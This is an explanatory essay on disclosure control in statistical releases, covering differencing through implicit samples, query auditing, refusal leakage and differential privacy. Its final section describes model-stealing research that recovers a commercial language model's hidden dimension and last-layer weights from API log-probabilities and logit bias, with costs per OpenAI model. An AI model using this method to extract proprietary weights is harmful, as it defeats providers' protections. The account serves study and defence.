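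These rules come from version 4.0 of the U.S. Census Bureau's methods handbook, dated September 2023. The 2021 version already had a cap on estimates and a 30-to-1 ratio. FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024) keeps the ratio and introduces a tracking sheet, on which each project records the running count and ratio for each sample. The Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) repeats that the count is cumulative and that researchers cannot avoid the board by splitting a request. Its guidelines for releasing results do not give the cap or the ratio and instead refer researchers to Section XI of the methods handbook. Version 4.0 ends at Section X, so there may be a newer version, and its limits could differ.

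### One project and three requests

Suppose a researcher wants to publish an article about the pay of 24,000 American workers. In her first request, she asks for 40 means with standard errors, five regressions with 20 coefficients each, a curve drawn through 40 points, and the sample size.

A journal reviewer then asks whether the results hold for full-time workers and under another way of calculating the standard errors. In her second request, the researcher reruns the five regressions for the 18,000 full-time workers and adds new standard errors for the 100 original coefficients. The implicit sample is the 6,000 part-time workers. She reports how many of them fall into each category in her regressions. Every category has at least three, and the officer approves the request.

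She then discovers that the records of two workers contain errors. She drops them and asks for everything in the first request again.

| Request | New estimates | Running count | Workers per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original results | 40 + 100 + 40 + 1 = 181 | 181 | 133 |
| Full-time workers and new standard errors | 100 + 1 + 50 = 151 | 332 | 72 |
| Original results without two workers | 40 + 100 + 40 + 1 = 181 | 513 | 47 |

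The officer refuses the third request because it creates an implicit sample of two workers, which is below the minimum of three. The running count is not a reason to refuse it, since the count is far below 5,000 and, with 24,000 workers, the ratio of workers to the count would not fall below 30 to 1 until the count passed 800.

For pay, the refusal is overcautious in a sample this large. The Bureau requires researchers to round most estimates to four significant digits. If mean pay is about $52,000, subtracting one rounded total from the other could give an error of up to $240,000, enough to hide the pay of two ordinary workers.

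But four digits reveal more when the figure is a small share. Suppose one of the 40 means is the share of workers injured on the job. In the original sample 296 were injured, including one of the two workers the researcher later dropped. The published shares would be 1.233% and 1.229%. A reader who knows that the samples contain 24,000 and 23,998 workers can work out that 296 and 295 were injured, so exactly one of the two dropped workers was injured. The Bureau makes researchers round sample sizes too, here to the nearest 500, but the survey's documentation may give the exact number.

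The researcher can report only the signs and significance of the corrected coefficients, which does not require a check of the implicit sample. If she later asks to publish the corrected numbers, she will be refused again. The slightly wrong estimates stay in print because they were released first.

The 30-to-1 limit stops a reader from solving for everybody in a sample, because it allows at most one figure for every thirty people, nearly 500 times fewer per person than the tables in the census reconstruction. But two equations can be enough to solve for one person, and only the check on implicit samples prevents that.

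### Giving checkers less to compare

Ritchie describes two agreements between checkers and researchers. One researcher needed many tables, so the checkers raised his threshold from 10 to 20 and then checked the program that produced the tables instead of each table. Another needed one large table, and the checkers gave him two chances to get it right, after which they would release no more versions.

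Limiting an output to two versions seems to me better protection against differencing than doubling the threshold. Two versions form one pair, which a checker can examine, while ten versions form 45 pairs. Doubling the threshold makes each cell safer by itself but does not limit the number of versions.

The simplest remedy is to release less. Ritchie expects researchers to justify every result they ask for. He mentions the risk from combining releases, but his main concern is that the time a checker spends on one person's unnecessary tables delays everyone else. The U.S. Census Bureau strongly discourages releasing results that will not be published, because they often come from samples that later change.

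Northern Ireland's health service falls between Ritchie's advice and the American rules. The Honest Broker Service's *Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026) bars counts below 10 and requires researchers to make sure that nobody can work out a smaller count by comparing tables, including those already cleared. Researchers must not resubmit cleared results or add new ones to a cleared file. Checkers therefore don't have to read the same table twice, but they also receive each new table without the earlier ones. The service doesn't require a running count of estimates.

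For his master's dissertation, *Streamlining Statistical Disclosure Control Methods for Health Data Research Output*, Diack (2019) wrote a software package to automate part of the comparison for eDRIS, the team that supports research on Scottish health records. He based it on a spreadsheet method for tracking differencing that a member of staff at another Scottish agency had shown him. The user records which variables each table in a study contains, and the package draws a network linking tables that share variables and reports which tables carry the most risk. He tried it on 28 tables from a doctoral project.

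A network of this kind helps a checker see where to look. To know whether anybody is exposed, the checker must still find out whether the samples behind two linked tables differ by a few people or by thousands. The tool covers only one study at a time. Diack also suggested measures that need no software, including charging projects by the number of outputs they produce.

### What checking costs

In 2024, the FSRDC told researchers to allow at least eight weeks for ordinary results and one week for signs and significance. In 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau quotes at least six weeks for ordinary results, or longer if the results go to the board. The Honest Broker Service allows up to 20 working days, and five for conference or journal abstracts. These times include waiting in a queue, so they do not show how many hours a check takes.

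Staff are short of time. Diack took on his project because checking was a large burden for the eDRIS team. Preen and colleagues quote a warning from DARE UK that a shortage of staff for output checks is already making it hard to expand research environments. Ritchie suggests that checkers reward good work by dealing first with requests that are well prepared and quick to check, and last with those from "chancers and idiots".

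Tracking implicit samples adds work for researchers. In a U.S. Census Bureau example, a researcher runs the same regression on five samples of firms: all firms, single-site firms, manufacturers, and the single-site and multi-site firms in the ten largest states. She has to supply statistics for nine groups, because the five samples create four implicit ones. Researchers who report only signs and significance avoid most of this work, so the rules give them a practical reason to release less.

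### Where the account fails

In the United States, the record of earlier releases mostly covers a single project. The U.S. Census Bureau requires researchers to name any implicit samples they know of that arise from other projects' results, but it concedes that knowing every earlier release from the same data can be "difficult if not impossible". At a minimum, it expects them to keep track of their own samples. Under the FSRDC's procedures, they must also understand how their samples relate to those of colleagues on the same project. If ten separate projects each release 800 estimates about the same 24,000 workers, no project falls below 30 workers per estimate, but together they release 8,000 estimates, one for every three workers.

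Revised samples are hard to track even within a project. A rounded sample size of 24,000 does not show whether two workers have left or 200 have joined, so the researcher needs the old list of workers to find out who was added or dropped. That list may no longer be easy to reach. The U.S. Census Bureau, for example, moves a finished project's files from its server to backup tape after two years, although it can restore them if a journal asks for changes.

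Environments that follow Ritchie's advice rely mainly on checkers' memory to keep track of earlier releases. Checkers look back only if they suspect that two releases are nearly identical, and a checker who never saw the first has little reason to suspect this. Ritchie also recommends that managers review a selection of the previous month's releases, which can catch a mistake, but not one that involves a table released a year earlier.

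All these arrangements also assume that researchers act in good faith. Ritchie tells checkers to report anyone they distrust to the manager. The Honest Broker Service does look for concealment, such as hidden tabs or text in the same colour as the background. It treats these as a possible breach and may sanction the researcher. The U.S. Census Bureau expects that some researchers will split requests, alter samples slightly or add a larger sample to improve their ratio. It treats such requests as a single request and may reject them.

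Researchers record their earlier releases themselves. In query auditing, by contrast, the system that answers the questions keeps the record and tests each new answer against the earlier ones. At an American centre, the researcher lists her implicit samples and updates a tracking sheet. She must also hand over the programs that created the samples, so a reviewer with enough time could find one that she left out. But if two researchers on separate projects agree that one will analyse a sample and the other will analyse the same sample minus one firm, neither project's programs will show the connection.

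## Auditing queries and limiting total privacy loss

A system that audits queries either answers each one exactly or refuses, depending on what it has already released. Encrypting the database would not prevent the leak, as Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist at Harvard, points out, because private information leaks through correct answers to permitted questions. The alternative to auditing is to add random noise to every answer and limit how much the answers can reveal together.

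### An exact test for totals

Suppose a service holds one confidential number per person and answers only questions about group totals. We can write each answered query as a row with one entry per person, 1 for those in the group and 0 for everyone else. If the people are Anna, Ben and Carla, the query for Anna and Ben's total is the row (1, 1, 0). A reader can add rows, subtract them and multiply them by constants, and do the same to the answers. All the rows she can make this way form the row space of the queries. Anna's number is the answer to the row (1, 0, 0), called her unit vector. If that row lies in the row space, the reader can calculate Anna's number.

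If a person's unit vector lies outside the row space, the reader can't work out that person's wage. Suppose that Anna and Ben together earn £50 an hour, and Ben and Carla earn £55. Raising Anna's and Carla's wages by £1 each and lowering Ben's by £1 leaves both totals unchanged. The same is true for a change of any size, so Anna's wage could be anything. Linear algebra guarantees that such a change exists for every unit vector outside the row space.

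This test catches combinations that comparing pairs would miss. For example, suppose there are two separate groups, P and Q, of ten people each, and one more person, r.

| Published total | People | Pay (£000) |
|---|---|---|
| r and P | 11 | 340 |
| r and Q | 11 | 360 |
| P and Q | 20 | 620 |

The first two totals add up to 700, counting r twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the third leaves 80, which is twice r's pay, so r earns £40,000. Every total passes a threshold of ten, and r's pay is too small a share of any total to fail a dominance test.

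The American rules on implicit samples would not catch this, because no group contains another. A stricter rule might look at everyone who is in one group but missing from the other. That rule would catch this case, since r is the only member of the first group who is missing from the third. But someone could get around it with four groups of ten, P, Q, S and T, by asking for four totals:

- r, P and S;
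- r, Q and T;
- P and Q;
- S and T.

For any two of these groups, each has at least ten members the other lacks. Adding the first two totals and subtracting the last two still gives twice r's pay.

Under the American limit of 30 people per estimate, the three-total version would go to the review board because it covers only 21 people. If P and Q had 100 people each, the three totals and three sample sizes would cover 201 people, or about 33 per estimate, and the request would pass. The row-space test works the same way for groups of any size.

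A computer runs the test by Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving simultaneous equations. It simplifies the rows as far as possible, and somebody is exposed exactly when a simplified row has a single non-zero entry. The method also handles weighted sums, such as the totals behind a regression whose explanatory variables are public. Chin and Ozsoyoglu proposed such a system, Audit Expert, in 1982. According to *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise*, researchers thought it suitable only for small databases when checking queries as they arrived, but it needs much less storage and time in a static mode. Storage matters because the simplified table can grow to almost one row per person, which for 100,000 people means up to ten billion entries.

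Passing the test means only that nobody can calculate an exact value from the totals alone. The total for Anna and Ben passes, although Ben can subtract his own wage from it to find Anna's. To catch this, the auditor can treat each person's wage in turn as already released and repeat the test. The test also does not account for what readers know about the possible values, such as a legal minimum wage.

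### Why yes/no data are harder

Vitaly Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with four secret values that are each 0 or 1. Suppose they show whether patients W, X, Y and Z have a disease, and a service releases three counts:

*w* + *x* + *y* = 1

*y* + *z* = 1

*x* + *z* = 1

If the values could be any numbers, many solutions would fit, and the row-space test would find nobody exposed. But each patient either has the disease or doesn't, and the last two counts show that X and Y have the same status. If both had the disease, the first count would be at least 2, so neither has it. Therefore W and Z do, and the three counts expose all four patients.

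Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2003) showed that checking yes/no data for such exposures is coNP-complete. An auditor can prove that a patient is safe by producing two lists that fit all the counts but give her different statuses. To prove that she is exposed, the auditor has to rule out every list in which her status is different, and 300 patients have 2³⁰⁰ possible lists. No known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) extended the result to other kinds of statistical query. They identified all the kinds that a computer can audit quickly and showed that auditing the rest is coNP-complete, if a plausible conjecture holds.

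Auditing is hard in the worst case, but it need not be hard for a table of 20 patients. The census attacks used commercial solvers to prove that only one list fitted a block, or that a fact about a household had to be true. An auditor could run the same software before publication. For a large database with thousands of overlapping counts, though, the solver may not finish.

Kleinberg and his co-authors also found a quick but conservative test. Suppose that Anna has the disease, Ben does not, and every released group contains both of them or neither. Swapping their statuses would leave every count unchanged, so no reader can tell from the counts which of them is ill. If everyone in the database has such a partner, the counts expose nobody. An auditor who requires this will refuse some harmless queries. The auditor also has to look at the true values to find the partners, so the refusals can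 leak information.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

Shmatikov reproduces an example by Kobbi Nissim. A user asks for the sum of three people's numbers and gets 15. She then asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor refuses because the answer would reveal a particular person's number. The largest must be at least 5, and only an answer of 5 would reveal anyone's number, because all three would then have to be 5. She can therefore infer from the refusal that all three numbers are 5.

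In another of Nissim's examples, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor refuses any answer that would reveal someone's number to within 1. A user asks for the sum of the first two numbers and the auditor refuses, so both must be close to 0 or both close to 100. She asks for the sum of the second and third and gets 50. The second number can't be close to 100, so the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50.

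With yes/no data a user can do this to almost everybody. Suppose she asks how many of the first two patients have a disease. If one does, the auditor can safely answer "1", because that doesn't show which. If the count is 0 or 2, the answer would reveal both patients' statuses, so the auditor refuses. Either way, she learns whether the two have the same status. After she asks about the second and third patients, the third and fourth, and so on, only two lists are possible, one with every status flipped from the other. If she knows one patient's status, perhaps her own, she can work out the rest. A minimum group size doesn't prevent this, because she can first get the count for a group of ten other people and then ask about that group plus the two patients.

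Krishnaram Kenthapadi's thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, describes this as a fundamental problem that earlier work had overlooked. He found that an attacker could use some previously proposed auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database.

Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy called simulatable auditing in 2005. The auditor decides whether to answer from the new question and the earlier questions and answers alone, without looking at the confidential data. The user could make the same decision herself, so she learns nothing new from a refusal. The auditor refuses if any answer that is still possible would expose somebody. Once the user knows that three numbers add up to 15, the auditor refuses to give the largest, whether it is 5 or 12.

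The row-space test for totals already works this way, because it depends only on who is in each group. For yes/no data, the strict version refuses every query, since any count might be zero, which would reveal every value in the group. Kenthapadi and his co-authors therefore proposed a weaker standard, under which an answer must not change the odds of any secret value by much, except with a small probability. If each patient has a 10% chance of having the disease, the chance that nobody in a group of 10 has it is about 35%, so the auditor refuses. For a group of 100 it is about one in 38,000, so the auditor might answer. This standard depends on correct assumptions about what users already believe. A user who knows that the 100 patients all come from one family would calculate different odds.

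Refusals matter less in an ordinary research environment than in an automatic system. A researcher who already sees the records learns nothing about them when a checker refuses her table, and outsiders usually never hear about the refusal. But outsiders do see blanked cells, and they can infer that the count in each is below the threshold and use that as another constraint.

### Users who pool their answers

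If three users each hold one of the totals for r, P and Q, none of them can work out r's pay alone, but together they can. An auditor who keeps a separate history for each user would miss this, so the auditor must keep one history for all users. A research environment needs a shared history anyway, because the results are usually published and any reader can combine them.

When users share a query history, one user's questions limit what everybody else can ask. After two researchers have received the totals for r and P and for r and Q, the auditor must refuse a third researcher who wants the total for P and Q, although she has done nothing unusual. For *n* people with one secret number each, the auditor can release at most *n* − 1 independent totals, because *n* of them would reveal everything. A study of 300 patients could therefore release at most 299, however many teams work on it, and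 someone could deliberately use them up on useless questions. This shared limit seems to be the main obstacle to using strict auditing in practice, more than computing time.

### Averaging away the noise

Adding noise avoids refusals, but adding fresh noise to each answer gives little protection against repeated questions, because the answers can be averaged. Suppose the true count is 412 and a service adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10 each time. The error in an average of *k* answers has a standard deviation of 10/√*k*, which is 1 after 100 requests and 0.2 after 2,500. With 2,500 answers, rounding the average to the nearest whole number almost certainly gives 412.

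The cell key method at ONS gives the same group the same noise every time, so users can't average the noise away by repeating a query. But a user can still ask for the same total in pieces. Men plus women gives one estimate, people under 40 plus people of 40 and over gives another, and each piece has its own noise. If the noise on each piece had a standard deviation of 10, each sum would typically be off by about 14, and averaging the sums from 50 different splits would reduce the error to about 2. A service that answers many questions must therefore add more noise to each answer, and it needs a way to calculate how much.

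### Differential privacy

Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith published the usual way of doing this, differential privacy, in 2006. It is a condition on the method that produces the results. Take any two datasets *D* and *D′* that are identical except that one contains an extra person. A method *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*] + *δ*.

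The number *ε* (epsilon) measures the privacy loss, and *δ* allows a tiny probability, such as one in a million, that the loss is larger. If *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is zero, including a person in the data makes any result at most about 10.5% more likely, because e^0.1 is about 1.105.

This limits what a reader can learn from somebody's record. With *ε* = 1, the results can multiply the reader's odds by at most 2.7. If she already thought there was a 10% chance that Anna has a disease, the results can raise it to at most 23%. The limit holds even if she knows everyone else's record, so whoever publishes the results doesn't have to guess what readers know. She can still learn things that would be true without Anna's record. If a study shows that smokers often get lung cancer, a reader who knows that Anna smokes will think her more likely to get it, whether or not Anna took part.

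For a count, the simplest method is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero. With a noise scale of 1/*ε*, adding one person shifts the peak by 1 and changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^*ε*. With *ε* = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, which hardly matters for a count of a million but makes a count of 12 useless. Totals of pay need a cap on each person's contribution, since otherwise a single very high salary could shift the total by any amount. With a cap of £100,000, the noise has to be 100,000 times as large as for a count.

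### Adding up the losses

Suppose a service releases two results with independent noise and a loss of *ε* each. The probability of seeing both is the product of their probabilities. Each probability can change by a factor of at most e^*ε*, so the product can change by a factor of at most e^2*ε*. The losses therefore add up, a rule called basic composition. A hundred releases with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 10. The rule holds even if each question depends on the earlier answers or different people ask the questions, so it covers users who pool their results.

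In the example of r, P and Q, suppose the secret numbers are 0 or 1 and the service releases each of the three counts with *ε* = 0.1. Every person is in two of the three groups, so each person's privacy loss is at most 0.2. A reader can still estimate r's number by adding the first two counts, subtracting the third and halving the result, but the estimate is off by about 12, so she learns almost nothing about whether the number is 0 or 1.

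Basic composition assumes that every release leaks as much as possible in the same direction. In fact the noise sometimes makes the truth look more likely and sometimes less, so the leaks partly cancel. Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan used this in 2010 to prove advanced composition. If there are *k* releases with a loss of *ε* each, the total loss is at most

*ε*√(2*k* ln(1/*δ′*)) + *kε*(e^*ε* − 1),

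except for an extra probability *δ′* that the user of the formula chooses. The table takes *δ′* as one in a million.

| Releases | Loss from each | Total by basic composition | Total by advanced composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 6.3 |

Both limits are valid, so a service can use the smaller one, which for ten releases is the simple sum. In the last row, each answer has ten times as much noise as in the second row, and the service can give a hundred times as many answers for the same total. The noise therefore has to grow with the square root of the number of answers. This fits Dinur and Nissim's theorem, under which roughly *n* questions are enough to reconstruct most of the data if the errors are much smaller than √*n*.

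A privacy budget is a fixed limit on the total privacy loss. Every release uses up part of it, and when none is left the service stops answering queries. The decision to stop depends only on the losses so far, not directly on the confidential values, so it reveals nothing more about them.

### Choosing the total as one goes

The formula for advanced composition assumes that the service fixes the number of releases and the loss from each in advance, but research teams rarely know these at the start. A team might incur a privacy loss of 0.5 on its first tables, then 0.3 on a regression that a journal reviewer asks for, then 0.2 on a correction. Under basic composition, the team can add these losses up as it goes, and the running total of 1.0 is correct.

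The advanced composition formula allows a small probability that the privacy loss exceeds its limit, and that probability applies only at one moment chosen in advance. It therefore doesn't cover a user who watches the results, continues until the noise happens to push the loss over the limit, and stops then. Ryan Rogers, Aaron Roth, Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan defined two tools for this case in 2016. A privacy filter takes a budget fixed in advance and stops the releases before they exceed it, even if the user chooses how much loss each query may add as she goes. A privacy odometer has no fixed budget and instead shows a running limit on the loss so far. This limit must hold at every moment at once, so it is somewhat larger than the one the formula gives for a single moment.

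The U.S. Census Bureau keeps a running count of released estimates, which resembles an odometer but is a cruder measure than privacy loss. A mean for 40 people and a mean for 400,000 each add one to the count, although the first reveals far more about each person.

### The budget for the 2020 Census

The theory does not determine how large the budget should be. In June 2021, the U.S. Census Bureau announced that it had set *ε* at 19.61 for the 2020 Census redistricting file, the detailed counts that states use to draw electoral districts. It allocated 17.14 of this to the tables about people and 2.47 to those about housing, and later products had separate budgets. The Bureau added no noise to the state totals that determine seats in Congress.

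Taken literally, a budget of 19.61 is a weak guarantee, since a result could in principle be e^19.61, or about 330 million, times as likely with someone in the data as without her. But this is a worst-case limit for all the tables together, from the nation down to the block, and a real attacker would have to extract the signal from every table to reach that limit. The Bureau team's own experiment is better evidence that the noise protects people. In that experiment, the noise cut the attack's success on the most exposed residents to 22%.

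Many users thought that the Census Bureau had added too much noise. According to *A Chronicle of the Application of Differential Privacy to the 2020 Census*, the new methods triggered an intense debate about whether they compromised the content and accuracy of the data. A larger privacy budget improves accuracy but weakens the privacy guarantee. The Bureau had planned to use differential privacy again in 2030.

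### The ban on noise

On 4 June 2026 the US Secretary of Commerce barred two of the department's agencies, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, from adding random noise to any statistical product they disseminate. The order, DAO 216-26, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), requires them to prefer "coarsening", which means rounding, grouping or publishing ranges. They may suppress figures only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would largely defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness.

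The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) notes that the published order gave no reason for the change. The order does make accurate and objective information a primary objective. A department spokesperson, quoted in Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), said that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's products, but did not respond when a reporter asked for examples. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, last revised in August 2026, similarly cites people's concern that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy.

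The Bureau reads the ban broadly, to include synthetic data and record swapping, which had protected census publications since 1990. The ban applies only to new products, and staff can still use internal files that already contain noise if they add no more. Some products based on state unemployment insurance records will keep their noise until the Bureau updates its agreements with the states that require noise.

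Outside researchers are exempt because the Bureau doesn't count their work as its own dissemination. Researchers at the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers may still use other methods, including noise, if their reports carry a disclaimer that the views are the author's own. The same applies to Bureau employees' journal articles, working papers and conference presentations.

### The criticism, and the delays

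Dwork and other researchers attacked the order within a month. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a guest post that many others in the field co-signed, argues that it will lead to less useful or fewer statistics, weaker protection, or both. The post accepts that coarsening and suppression worked for most national totals. They failed, it argues, for small areas and narrowly defined industries, which is why statisticians invented noise methods. John Abowd, a former chief scientist at the Bureau who led the reconstruction experiment, told the public radio network NPR, whose report Montana Public Radio carried, that the Bureau would have to redesign its 2030 redistricting data completely and that most mapmakers would probably find the result unusable. Damien Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, makes the more general point that taking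 away tools does not remove the trade-off between accuracy and confidentiality. (He is the Ted who writes the privacy blog.)

Dwork and her co-signers say that political interest drove the order, and point to campaigners who objected that differential privacy would make it impossible to learn individuals' citizenship from the census. At a statistics conference that summer, Bureau officials denied any political objective but conceded that the Bureau would no longer be able to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. Audience members at a session described in The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026) complained that the department had bypassed public and expert review.

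The first visible effect came in August, when the Bureau postponed the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, its large annual survey of households. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, told the Secretary of Commerce in a letter on 4 September that the delay was a direct result of the order. The Census Bureau (2026) then scheduled the one-year estimates for 29 October, and they came out about six weeks later than usual. In late November the next set, normally due in December, still had no release date, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo*. The head of the survey had left on 13 November, and the site's anonymous sources disagreed about whether the order was the cause.

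The Bureau expects to move the survey fully to permitted methods by 2029. It plans to publish a trial product for the 2030 Census in mid-2027 and ask for comments. Most of its economic indicators already rely on suppression and will not change.

### What exact tables can and cannot promise

No fixed rule for coarsening can satisfy differential privacy with a useful budget. Suppose an agency rounds counts to the nearest 5, so that 12 always becomes 10 and 13 always becomes 15. The probability of publishing 15 is then 1 if the thirteenth person is in the data and 0 if she isn't, and no finite *ε* allows that difference. The same is true of any rule without randomness, unless it publishes the same figure whatever the data. An agency that doesn't add noise therefore can't keep a running total of privacy loss.

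It can still audit, and the brewery example in Dwork's post shows why it would need to. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Publishing any company's number of employees would be illegal, so the agency publishes coarser totals for beer-related employees in North Bend (17) and South Bend (28), and for brewery employees (32) and bottling employees (13) in the county. Infinitely many solutions fit these totals if the values can be any numbers. But two of the companies, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, are publicly owned. If the agency also publishes a total of 20 for publicly owned companies, a reader can add it to North Bend's 17, subtract the 13 bottling employees and halve the result to find that the North Bend brewery has 12 employees. This is the same calculation as for r, P and Q, and coarsening each figure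 separately did not prevent it.

An agency with a fixed list of tables could catch this before publication by running the row-space test, or a solver for counts, on the whole list together with everything it has already published. That is demanding but possible for a modest set of national tables, and much harder for a survey with thousands of small-area tables. The agency would also have to keep a record of what it has published for as long as anyone might want to use the old tables.

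Rounding protects people less as more figures are published. In a town of 10,000 people, √*n* is 100, while rounding to the nearest 5 changes a count by at most 2. With enough varied counts, Dinur and Nissim's attack would still work despite errors that small. The agency can prevent this by publishing fewer figures or rounding much more coarsely, but either would remove most of the detail for small areas. Vadhan told Talking Points Memo that coarsening and suppression "can often be reverse engineered and undone".

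Outside researchers still face this problem despite their exemption. If a researcher adds noise to a total, subtracting it from an exact official total leaves the noise in the difference, so the people counted in only one of the totals keep some protection. But if she releases an exact total and the official one no longer contains noise, the difference is exact. Checkers at the data centres may therefore have to compare research results with official tables more carefully than before.

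## Recovering a language model's last layer from its scores

The number of independent answers in a collection is its rank. In a pay database, the rank of the released totals shows how close a reader is to working out everyone's pay. In 2024 two teams applied the same linear algebra to commercial language models whose customers could see scores for possible next tokens but not the models' weights. One team recovered the last matrix of two OpenAI models for less than $20 in fees, apart from an ambiguity that no number of scores can remove.

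### Why the scores lie in a small space

A language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden state *g*. The length of this list is the model's hidden dimension, *h*, also called its width. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix *W* to get the logits *z*, one for each token in the vocabulary:

*z* = *Wg*.

*W* has a row for each token and *h* columns. Vocabularies are usually much larger than hidden dimensions. Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, so it calculates 32,000 logits from only 4,096 numbers. For every prompt, the logits are a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of *W*, with the hidden state as the weights. Once somebody has 4,096 linearly independent lists of logits, every further list is a weighted sum of those.

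### A model with five tokens

Suppose a model has a hidden dimension of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens. The company keeps the weights secret, but a user gets the logits for three prompts, A, B and C.

| Token | Secret weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| fish | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| bird | 2, 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| the | 1, −1 | −1 | 2 | −4 |

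The hidden states, also secret, are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−1, 3). For prompt A, the logit of "bird" is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4.

In every row, C equals twice A minus B. The user could spot this by hand, but with thousands of prompts she would use a singular value decomposition. This calculation splits a table of numbers into separate patterns and gives each a size, its singular value. The number of singular values above zero is the table's rank. This table's singular values are 10.4, 5.8 and 0, so its rank is 2, and so is the hidden dimension. Real logits contain small errors, which turn the zeros into small numbers. If the company reported −1.1 instead of −1 for "cat" under C, the last singular value would be 0.04, and the user would still see a steep drop after the second.

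The user can also get most of *W*. Columns A and B are already a version of it, because together they equal *WG*, where *G* is the 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the hidden states for A and B. With more prompts, the decomposition gives a more accurate version, again equal to *W* multiplied by some invertible *h* × *h* matrix. She can't find out which matrix, because a model with last matrix *WG* and hidden states *G*⁻¹*g* would produce exactly the same logits for every prompt.

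This ambiguity doesn't change the relations between tokens. In the secret weights, "fish" is "cat" plus "dog", "bird" is twice "cat" plus "dog", and "the" is "cat" minus "dog". The same relations hold in columns A and B, where (1, 3) + (2, 1) = (3, 4). So the user learns six numbers, two for each of the last three tokens, while the other four of the ten weights depend on *G*.

Two prompts are exactly enough for this. They give ten equations in fourteen unknowns, made up of ten weights and four hidden-state numbers. Four of the unknowns can never be determined, which leaves ten to solve for. A third prompt adds five equations but only two unknowns, its own hidden state, so the three spare equations confirm what the user already knew.

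Once a user knows A and B, withholding some of the logits does little to hide them. Suppose the company shows only the logits for "cat" and "dog" for a new prompt, and both are 5. The only combination of A and B that fits is twice A plus B, so the user can work out 10 for "fish", 15 for "bird" and 0 for "the". Readers of statistical tables fill in suppressed cells in the same way.

An output checker would have no reason to block any single list of logits, because no list reveals a weight on its own. The attack depends on the rank of the whole collection. Once the rank reaches *h*, the linear part of the attack is complete and further prompts add nothing to it.

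### The attack on OpenAI's models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues first tested the method on six open models, whose true weights they could look up. In five of the six, they found the hidden dimension exactly or missed it by one. For GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768. The model's hidden states use only 757 directions at normal numerical precision, so the method had correctly measured the number in use.

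To check the recovered matrices, the researchers used the true weights to find the best *G* and then measured the remaining error. The error per weight was typically between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a matrix of random starting weights.

The team knew of no commercial service that returned complete lists of logits. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the model's probabilities) for the five most likely tokens, and it let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Each answer could therefore reveal the relative scores of about four tokens, and the team assembled complete lists from millions of answers. Log-probabilities determine the logits only up to a constant for each prompt, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but this does not prevent the attack.

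OpenAI gave permission for tests on five models that it offered on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last matrix | Error per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not attempted |
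| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not attempted |

One sentence in the paper says that both attacks worked on all five models, but its results table shows that the team recovered the matrix only from ada and babbage. For gpt-3.5 they recovered only the hidden dimension, and the introduction puts the cost of this at under $200. OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the team not to publish the two for gpt-3.5. The team could publish the other three because OpenAI had retired those models. They also deleted the data from the attack.

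Carlini and colleagues also used the singular values to infer a design choice. Models usually rescale the hidden state just before the last layer, and one common method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the hidden state's average. This removes one direction, so the rank falls by one if an attacker subtracts the mean logits from every list. They saw this drop in ada and babbage and concluded that both use LayerNorm.

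### The width of gpt-3.5

The other team, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, published *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) at about the same time. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of scores from gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. The singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, but the team estimated the hidden dimension at 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted lists can only raise the apparent dimension. About 504 corrupted lists would raise it from 4,096 to 4,600.

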